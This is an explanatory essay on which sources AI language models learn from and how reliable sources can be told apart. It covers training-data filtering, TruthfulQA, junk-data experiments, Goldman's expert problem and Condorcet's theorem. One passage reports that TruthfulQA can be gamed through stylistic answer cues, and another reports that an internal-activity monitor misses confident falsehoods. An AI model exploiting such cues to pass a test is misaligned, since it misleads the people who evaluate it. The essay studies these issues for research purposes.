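# Whose wisdom should an AI system draw on, and how can the wisest sources be identified?

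## What does it mean for an AI system to draw on a source?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learned to do this by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. Whatever the model states about medicine or marriage therefore goes back to sources, meaning the people, institutions, publications or websites to which one could in principle trace a claim or a piece of advice. Some of those sources knew what they were talking about, but many did not. Deciding which sources should carry weight with such a system, and working out how to recognise them, is partly an engineering problem and partly a very old philosophical one.

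Sources reach a model at three points. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or written principles to shape how the model behaves. Retrieval happens after training, when the system looks up documents in response to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

### Pretraining

Most companies reveal little about how they build their training text, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the process for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents in total. Automated rules removed blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, leaving about 38.8 billion documents.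 Deleting copies and near-copies reduced that to 9.7 billion.

The team then scored every remaining page for "quality" with a small classifier, a program that learns to sort text from examples. The team took its examples of good text from collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and from ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It used a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. The classifier doesn't check whether claims are true, so a clear, friendly page that is mistaken may well outscore a correct but clumsy one.

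The team then had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. They trained many very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests that prioritised science, medicine, mathematics and code. This gave science and software pages considerably more weight. One of the tests covers social common sense, but little in the set would reward sound advice on a family quarrel. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model whose training outsiders can audit step by step, relied on filters that others had already applied and simply weighted each dataset in proportion to its size on disk.

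A model can usually tell where a training text came from only if the text itself includes that information. For *OPEN-1B*, the developers joined documents end to end with a separator and cut the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens, so part of a long article can end up in a different window from its title and byline. A page's web address isn't part of its prose, so the model never receives it unless developers add it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned. To address this, they attached an identifier to every document and then taught the model to cite it, which worked on artificial data without much damage to the model's ability to predict text. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a related method that adds identifiers during a further round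 of pretraining, for models with three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

A model asked when the school year starts will probably answer September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia, India and Japan. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, suspected that such a model has learned the other facts but not which country each applies to. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, placing the web address, country and continent in front of each article for only one model in each pair. Then they put the same question to both models, naming first one country and then another. At three billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the locally correct answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, against 21.4% for the model trained without them. The gain is small and concerns geography rather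 than trustworthiness, but it is evidence that a model can make some use of provenance when developers leave it in the training text.

Outsiders have had to wait for a law to learn what commercial models are trained on. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages collected by the company's own crawler, material from partners, conversations of users who have not opted out, and text from other AI models, including GPT-5.4. It identifies websites only by category, such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of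 Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similar but also lists "acquired physical texts". In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that it evaluated 38 such summaries and found no provider that named the specific sites it crawls.

So the developer's engineers make the choice at this stage, mostly through automatic filters. Site owners have some say, since both companies describe crawlers that obey a site's instructions to stay away. OpenAI also consults a US government list of notorious copyright infringers when it decides which sites to leave out. That is a sensible legal precaution, but it doesn't show whether a site is accurate. Text from other models can be hard to trace, since GPT-5.4 may have had no record of where it picked up a claim that it wrote for GPT-5.5's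 training.

### Post-training

After pretraining, a model only continues the text it is given. Developers then turn it into an assistant using a much smaller body of material, whose sources they choose more deliberately. OpenAI's summary mentions "experienced professionals" who created examples of real office and professional work. Anthropic's summary mentions preference data, which record which of several answers a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another model, and the model being trained normally learns only which answer won, not the judge's name, qualifications or reasons.

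A model can also draw on written principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's equivalent is known as Claude's constitution. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Both are philosophers by training. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic says one goal of post-training Claude Sonnet 5.5 is for the model to behave in line with the constitution's values, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude itself uses the document to write training data. A few identifiable people therefore influence the model's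 conduct more than any single author on the web can. The source is also unusually easy to trace, because the document has a title and named authors and the model works directly with its text.

### Retrieval

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. A search engine ranks documents, and the model selects which to open, rely on or quote. Users also influence the selection when they attach a file or name a website. A document usually comes with its address, so the model can consider who published it before assessing what it says, which was mostly not possible in pretraining.

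It does not always use this advantage. In 2024 Google released AI Overviews, a feature that summarises a handful of search results at the top of the page, and some users soon received advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) attributes this advice to joke posts on Reddit and articles from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which the model had treated as factual.

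### Reliability, credibility and popularity

The glue episode involved confusing three distinct properties of a source. Reliability is how often a source's claims in a given domain are true. Credibility is how believable the source seems to whoever is judging it. Popularity is how widely people read, link to, follow or repeat it.

A source can be reliable, credible or popular without being either of the other two. Suppose someone wants to know how high a river rose in a flood forty years ago. A retired lock-keeper's log has every level right, but it looks like scrap paper and lies in a drawer, so it is only reliable. A website with a crest, footnotes and the name of an invented institute gives a wrong figure, and its few dozen visitors believe it, so it is only credible. Two million people share a post that says the water reached the cathedral spire, but they share it because it is funny,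 so it is only popular.

Credibility, unlike the other two, depends on who is judging. Most human readers did not find a post about glue on pizza credible, but it was credible enough for an AI system to summarise. Reliability depends on the domain, so the lock-keeper may be very unreliable on the causes of the flood.

An expert, as the term is used here, has a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice can't judge claims in that domain from their own knowledge, so they have to judge the sources instead. Almost everyone is a novice in almost every domain. An epistemic authority is a source whose belief gives others good reason to believe the same, and need not be an expert. A neighbour who watched an accident from her window is an authority on which car braked first, even if she has no expertise in traffic. Conversely, a toxicologist paid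 by a chemical company may be a real expert whose public statements are poor evidence of what he believes.

### Wisdom

Expertise does not guarantee good advice. A surgeon may know everything about an operation and still misjudge whether a frightened patient of ninety should have it. As a working definition, wisdom is good judgement about hard practical problems, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge and considering other perspectives. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account, written with AI in mind, in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They are computer scientists and psychologists, including the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann.

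They argue that people need wisdom because real problems are often intractable. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," they write, because every problem would have a correct answer and the information to find it. In real problems, the values at stake may share no common scale, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the situation may lie far outside anyone's experience. People cope with object-level strategies, which manage the problem itself. These include rules of thumb, stories that make sense of a situation, and formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. But these strategies conflict, as the folk sayings "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

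People therefore need metacognitive strategies, which they use to manage their own thinking. They notice what information is missing and get it, decide which rule fits the case, and check whether the result makes sense. One of the group's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who recognises that she is out of her depth and consults a junior colleague because he knows a patient's history better than she does. She considers whether the patient's circumstances limit what her colleague can tell her, then adopts his opinion. On this account, deference of this kind (adopting a view because its source holds it) is part of wisdom. This is a problem for any plan to have an AI system simply defer to the wise, because picking the right person to defer to already takes some wisdom.

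Psychologists define wisdom in different ways, and the differences matter when looking for wise sources. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, which suggests that we might test for it as we test for other expertise. Balance Theory adds the moral condition that a wise person uses knowledge for the common good and balances different people's interests over the short and long term. A shrewd adviser who served only himself would not meet this condition, however good his forecasts. The MORE Model focuses on the inner resources, such as openness and the ability to manage uncertainty, that people use to meet life's challenges. Johnson and colleagues find much the same skills in all of these models: humility about what one knows, sensitivity to context, and the balancing of interests and viewpoints. But they draw partly on surveys of wisdom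 researchers, who read one another's work, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. They also hold that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. If so, an AI system would do better to weigh particular pieces of advice than to keep a list of wise people.

### A loan to a brother

A user might ask an AI assistant whether to lend money to a brother who gambles. The reply might reflect thousands of old forum threads, a rater's past preference for a warm answer over a blunt one, and a debt charity's page that the system had just found.

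Part of the question, what usually happens after such loans, can be checked. A researcher could follow several hundred of them and count how many borrowers repaid and how many were gambling again within the year. Comparing those counts with what debt counsellors, newspaper columnists and worried relatives had predicted would give each source a track record, meaning a record of how its past claims compared with what happened.

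Counting outcomes can produce a track record on whether a loan would help the brother, but not on what the user owes him. Suppose she lends the money and never gets it back, but he remembers the kindness for the rest of his life. Or suppose she refuses, and he stops gambling and stops speaking to her. Neither outcome settles whether she treated him as she should have, and two people who accept every figure in the study could still disagree about it. Some answers are still better than others, and an adviser who forgets that she has children to feed has missed something. What she owes him also surely depends in part on whether a loan would help.

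### The many or the one who knows

Plato considers the problem of whose judgment to follow in *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape, partly because people will otherwise think that Socrates' friends cared more for their money than for his life. Socrates replies that an athlete in training heeds the praise and blame of only his physician or trainer, and will ruin his body if he follows the crowd instead. He then asks whether, on questions of justice, one should follow the many or "the one man who has understanding". Crito agrees that it should be the one.

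Crito agrees rather quickly. Anyone can see whether a trainer's pupils get stronger or get injured. Socrates believes that bad advice about justice also damages a part of the person, but he offers no comparable way to observe the damage, and he does not say who the one man is. He then reasons the matter through with Crito from principles they both already accept.

In *Topics*, Aristotle is more accommodating and accepts the opinions of both the crowd and the wise as places to begin an argument. He separates demonstration, which starts from premises that are true and need no further support, from dialectical reasoning, which starts from generally accepted opinions. These are the opinions of everyone, of the majority, or of the philosophers ("the wise", in other translations), whether all of them, most of them, or the "most notable and illustrious". He warns against opinions that only seem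 to be generally accepted, but he gives no corresponding test for whether an illustrious philosopher deserves the fame, even though fame is closer to popularity than to reliability.

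## Why does imitating common text reproduce common errors?

Pretraining gives a model something close to popular opinion, with each view weighted by how often people wrote it down. This follows from how developers score the model's predictions.

### Prediction follows frequency

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

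H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here x runs over the possible continuations, p(x) is the share of training documents in which x comes next, and q(x) is the probability the model gives x. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a common continuation.

Suppose 100 documents contain the words "the long-term effect of cracking your knuckles is". In 70 of them the next word is "arthritis", which is false, and in the other 30 it is "nothing". If a model gives "arthritis" a probability of q and "nothing" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero, which happens at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 0.61. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 95% would leave only 5% for the word that appears in 70 of the documents. Its loss would be about 2.11, so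 training would push it back towards the false answer.

The result holds for any number of continuations. Cross-entropy equals H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which the model can't change. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the model does best by setting q equal to p. Neither formula has a term for whether x is true. If rheumatologists wrote the 30 correct documents and the other 70 descended from one chain email, p would be the same. Deleting near-copies, as the Olmo 3 team did, removes copies of the email but not documents by 70 people who repeat its claim in their own words. Such repetition can also mislead a human reader who sees agreement between sources.

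The way a system picks its words from these probabilities can make errors more common. If it draws them at random in proportion to q, about seven answers in ten will be false. If it always takes the most likely word, every answer will be false, even though only 70% of the answers in the text are.

A model that picks the most likely word can still be right when most documents are wrong, if their errors are scattered. Suppose 40 of 100 documents give the right product of two large numbers, and the other 60 give twenty different wrong products, three documents each. The right product then has a probability of 40% and each wrong one has 3%, so the model gives the right product.

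Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely real training follows these frequencies. Small models were trained on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability and divide the other half among the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, a slight preference for the truth that smaller models did not show. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, falling below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models did give somewhat less probability to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov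 has no measured explanation for this.

Popular misconceptions resemble the false rule much more than the random slips. People who are wrong about knuckle cracking nearly all make the same mistake, so their errors reinforce a single wrong answer.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls errors of this kind imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the model's training distribution. It contrasts them with mistakes that come from learning the text badly, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A better predictor should make fewer mistakes like that but produce more imitative falsehoods.

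TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing literally false, so "no comment" is truthful but a horoscope isn't.

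The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. The human score of 94% came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, truthfulness fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model gave the answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

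That example also shows a weakness in the headline finding, since the small model was truthful partly because it hadn't answered the question. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly between the smallest and largest GPT-3, from 14.2% to 18.2%. But larger models also did worse on Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice version, where a model can't score well by being vague.

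A critic could also object that TruthfulQA selected questions that the largest GPT-3 had failed. That surely lowered its score, but the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the selection, showed the same pattern. TruthfulQA also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, so the form of the questions probably did not cause their errors.

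### What happened to the finding

But an appendix to the same paper covers four newer models, and in three of them truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the larger versions were again less truthful than the smaller ones. DeepMind's Gopher was pretrained on more heavily filtered text with more scientific sources, and OpenAI's InstructGPT was trained on human preferences.

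*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the trend no longer held even for base models, which have had no post-training. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounted for much of the improvement.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) tracks how the relationship between truthfulness and common-sense scores changes across 63 base models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, eight models of up to 12 billion parameters, scores on TruthfulQA fell as scores on the common-sense test HellaSwag rose (a nearly perfect negative correlation of −0.989). Among large models from several other families, the two scores rose together. The size at which the relationship changed varied about sixtyfold between families, and Amin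 found no decline at any size in Phi and Qwen3, whose developers curated their training text more carefully. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the text, because the Qwen developers changed other parts of their training recipe between generations. Still, if the decline depends on the training recipe, it is not a general property of large models.

TruthfulQA scores call for some caution because patterns in the answers can help a model pick the true one. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory use such patterns to reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's team responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) then found that a classifier using six features of style, such as hedging and length, could pick out the true answer in that version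 68.9% of the time, also without seeing the question. True answers open with a negation four times as often as false ones, so a model may gain some points by learning that debunkings tend to begin with "No". The project removed about 40% of the pairs to eliminate most of these clues, and the ranking of models hardly changed, so the comparisons between models are probably sounder than the absolute scores.

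### Popular text and "brain rot"

TruthfulQA concerns popular claims, while Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, studied popular text regardless of what it claimed. They continued pretraining four chat models on posts from Twitter (now X), then gave each a short round of instruction training.

They defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. A post was junk if it was under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts were over 100 tokens long and had 500 or fewer. The second was based on content. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked a post as junk if it contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait, unsupported claims or boasts about an enviable lifestyle, and its labels agreed with human ones 76% of the time. Each junk set had the same number of tokens as its control set, about 1.22 million, and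 the training settings were identical. Further training on any tweets changed the models somewhat, so the results would have been hard to interpret without the control sets.

Junk defined by engagement did more damage to Meta's Llama 3 8B than junk defined by content. On school science questions that required step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 57.2% after training on engagement junk and 74.9% after training on control text. (An appendix gives 72.1% for the control.) On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long document, it scored 71.0 after engagement junk and 90.5 after control text. Content junk lowered the reasoning score by 8.9 points and the RULER score by 7.6, and replacing a fifth of that junk with control posts removed the whole reasoning loss. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B lost much less from engagement junk, dropping 4.5 points in reasoning and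 4.3 on RULER.

Popularity had an effect separate from length. Training on posts with more than 500 interactions instead of posts with none lowered Llama's reasoning score by 16.6 points, while training on short posts instead of long ones lowered it by 10.0. Popularity also had little correlation with the quality of a post's content. Developers who chose text by how widely people shared it would therefore not be selecting for quality, and might be selecting for something harmful.

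In 84% of the failures after training on engagement junk, the model gave no reasoning before its answer. Popular tweets rarely explain their reasoning, which suggests that a model imitating text picks up its style as well as its content.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the damaged Llama. They gave it ten times as much instruction training, using 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of cleaner web text. The junk had lowered the original model's scores by about 20 points in reasoning and 23 on the long-document test. The best results after retraining were still 17.3 and 9 points below the original, so retraining recovered more than half of the long-document loss but very little of the reasoning loss. Asking the damaged model to criticise its own answers made its errors more frequent, but after repeated criticism from GPT-4o-mini it reasoned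 at about the normal rate again.

The paper's subtitle is now "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X", which roughly fits its scope. Training a finished model only on tweets is very different from including some tweets among trillions of other tokens, and the attempted repairs were tiny by pretraining standards. The posts date from around 2010. The experiment also didn't test whether the models adopted the claims in the tweets. It supports a narrower conclusion, that popular text can degrade a model's reasoning even when developers have no particular falsehood to worry about.

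### What the context adds

The knuckle example assumed that all 100 documents looked alike up to the crucial word. In practice they would differ. Suppose 80 of them are forum posts, of which 68 blame arthritis, and 20 are medical reference pages, of which 2 do. The total is still 70. But a model that can recognise the two kinds of page will do best by giving "arthritis" 85% on a forum and only 10% on a reference page. Its average loss falls from 0.61 to about 0.40. Training to predict text therefore rewards a model for learning which kinds of writing tend to contain which claims, and the context in p matters as much as the count. (Labelling documents with their sources would presumably make this easier.)

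So the model may have learned the true answer along with the false one. But a casual question doesn't lead it to answer like the reference page, since casual questions usually appear on forums. The TruthfulQA results give some evidence of this. The same GPT-3 was truthful on 58.1% of questions with the encouraging prompt and on 12.5% with one designed to elicit falsehoods. However, only 21.4% of its answers under the encouraging prompt were both true and informative, against 18.2% with the ordinary prompt, so most of the improvement in truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

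Post-training can reduce a model's tendency to repeat common errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. GPT-4 then correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data included TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may come from memorized answers. On exam questions, the base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training weakened that match considerably.

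Further training doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that several models' accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after preference training. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model still learns by imitation, but from better-chosen example answers. *TruthRL* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why this can make a model less truthful. When a model is trained to reproduce correct answers containing facts it hasn't learned, it also learns to assert things it has no information about. In the paper's tests, plain fine-tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of made-up answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded truthfulness, applied to a Llama model with access to retrieved documents, cut made-up answers by 24.1% compared with prompting alone.

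The outcome therefore depends on what the later training rewards, and rewarding truth requires someone who already knows the answer. Each TruthfulQA question comes with a source that supports the accepted answers, but there is no such source for what a woman owes a brother who gambles. A model will have learned how often people write that family comes first, just as it learned what they often write about knuckles, but a trainer who wants to correct it can only replace that frequency with somebody's judgement.

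### When bad text helps

If a model learns to recognise bad text by training on it, removing all of it could make the model harder to correct. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this with toxic language. Filtering a large public text collection made a model less likely to write abuse but also worse at recognising it. The trade-off was worthwhile in that case, since a filter that removed about 9% of the text lowered the model's score for producing toxicity by 18.1 and its score for identifying toxicity by only 1.0.

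Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every copy got the same amount of clean text, while the 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

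They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which doesn't retrain the model at all. The researchers look for a direction in its internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and shift the activity away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An automated rater scored the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. These are the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups:

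| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained only on clean text but ended up less toxic under every method, although the difference after supervised fine-tuning was small. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it hardly affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but noticeably worsened its predictions. When 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the one trained only on clean text.

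Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A model must represent more concepts than it has separate places for, so rare concepts overlap with unrelated ones, and trying to suppress a rare concept disturbs the others. In a toy network, they found that the overlap shrank as they added examples of a rare pattern. When Olmo-1B's training data included 4chan, simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from the model's internal activity.

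The same method may not work for falsehoods. Abuse is often recognisable from its vocabulary, but "the long-term effect is arthritis" could be a true sentence about something else. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to detect mistakes. It caught ordinary prediction errors, but on confidently stated falsehoods from TruthfulQA it did little better than chance in all three models tested. This was only one kind of monitor, but the result makes sense because a model that repeats a common misconception has predicted its training text correctly, so there may be no prediction error to detect.

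The case against using frequency as a guide to truth still holds, because better-chosen text or a different reward improved the models. The case for deleting every bad page is weaker. A developer who can reliably label misinformation may do better to keep some of it, as a medical school keeps examples of quackery. Without reliable labels, keeping it would only add to the 70 documents.

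## How can a non-expert tell which source to believe?

Socrates wanted Crito to follow the one man who understands justice, but didn't explain how to find him. In *Charmides*, another of Plato's dialogues, he asks whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) sets out the modern version of the problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other.

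Suppose a man with a bad back consults two surgeons. One recommends an operation, and the other says the operation won't help and recommends exercise. At least one of them is wrong, so he can't decide just by believing what people tell him, and he has no time to train as a surgeon. Another surgeon could check their claims against her own knowledge of backs, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration, but the patient doesn't have that knowledge.

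The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought this too pessimistic. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman listed five kinds of comparable evidence about experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

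An AI system faces a similar choice when it searches the web and finds both surgeons' pages. It may have learned enough medicine in training to follow reasoning that the patient can't, but it usually sees only what people have chosen to put online.

### The experts' arguments

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. A patient whose two surgeons disagree about an operation can't check a claim about how discs heal or judge how strongly it supports operating. But if the first surgeon has an answer to every objection from the second, while the second never answers the first, the patient may infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because it rests on the surgeon's performance and not on the premises. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone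 replies, since a witness can be coached to do that.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that even the pattern of replies is of little use in a real controversy. A well-prepared lobbyist will have a rebuttal to everything, and will seem more convincing than any genuine expert who isn't also a good debater. Grundmann, in *Experts*, adds that requiring good rebuttals wouldn't help, because only another expert could tell which ones are good. They seem to be right about public debates, where both sides have rehearsed. But if a source never responds to a well-known objection, a novice still has some reason to doubt it.

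Arguments are easy to find on the web and easy to fake, since a language model can write a fluent rebuttal of almost anything. A system with some medical knowledge can assess some of the premises directly, which is better than judging how well each side argues. But it may have learned a common misconception in pretraining, and then the mistaken surgeon's premises will seem more plausible.

### Agreement from other experts

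The patient might ask ten more surgeons and go with the majority. Goldman objects that the extra opinions may add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be a claim, ¬H its being false, and X(H) the fact that source X believes it. On learning X(H), a listener should multiply the odds on H by the likelihood ratio:

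P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | ¬H)

This compares how likely X is to believe the claim if it is true with how likely X is to believe it if it is false. If a second source, Y, believes it as well, the ratio becomes:

P(X(H) & Y(H) | H) / P(X(H) & Y(H) | ¬H)

By the rules of probability, that is the same as:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | ¬H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & ¬H)]

The first bracket is the ratio for X alone, and the second is what Y adds. The second compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, Y always agrees, so the second bracket is 1/1 and Y adds nothing.

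The same thing happens even if Y is less devoted. Suppose Y repeats only 40% of X's beliefs and picks them without regard to whether they are true. The second bracket is then 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Many websites that republish other people's health advice probably come close to this.

Suppose X asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1:1. X's assertion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 0.8. A second source with the same reliability multiplies the odds by 4 again if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that only the truth of the claim explains why they agree. Sources that merely copy X leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. An editor who checks what X asserts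 and repeats 90% of the true claims but only 60% of the false ones falls between these cases, multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| Who asserts the claim | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| One source | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| That source and a thousand copies | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| That source and the editor | 6:1 | 0.86 |
| Two independent sources | 16:1 | 0.94 |

Mistaking copies for independent sources can make a system far too confident. If it found the original and nine copies and treated them as ten independent sources, it would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and put the chance of error at about one in a million, when it is really one in five. Conversely, a small independent group can outweigh a large dependent one. If three independent sources assert the claim, and a fourth denies it along with a thousand copies of the fourth, the odds are still 16:1 in favour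 (assuming that every source is as reliable in denying as in asserting). Goldman says he wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

A novice therefore needs to know how each source came to its view. Y's agreement counts if Y had separate evidence, such as another experiment, or if Y examined X's reasons and would have noticed at least some mistakes. Scientists are supposed to criticise one another, so Goldman thinks a novice can presume they are partly independent and give weight to near-unanimity. When experts are more evenly divided, he thinks counting them usually doesn't show which side is right. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we could treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same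 field so often share influences.

Levy points out that scientists are right to depend on one another. They rely on co-authors whose work they couldn't repeat, and a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. Outsiders can't tell healthy reliance from herding, which is why climate contrarians accuse their opponents of groupthink. Goldman's formula gives part of the answer. The biologist's agreement counts, even if her colleagues influence her, as long as she is somewhat less likely to agree with them when they are wrong than when they are right. But the patient would have to guess how much less likely, and the formula doesn't help him do that.

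A system reading the web has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It can quickly count the pages that make a claim, and it can often detect copying from identical wording, links and dates. But a paraphrase without a link is hard to trace to its source. The system can therefore count sources much more easily than it can tell how much each one adds to the evidence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting the majority. He considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

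For N voters (an odd number) who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is:

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every k that makes a majority, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the case of three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 21.6%, and each of the three ways for exactly two to be right has a chance of 14.4%, so the chance that the majority is right is 64.8%. That chance rises to 84.6% with 25 jurors and about 97.9% with 101.

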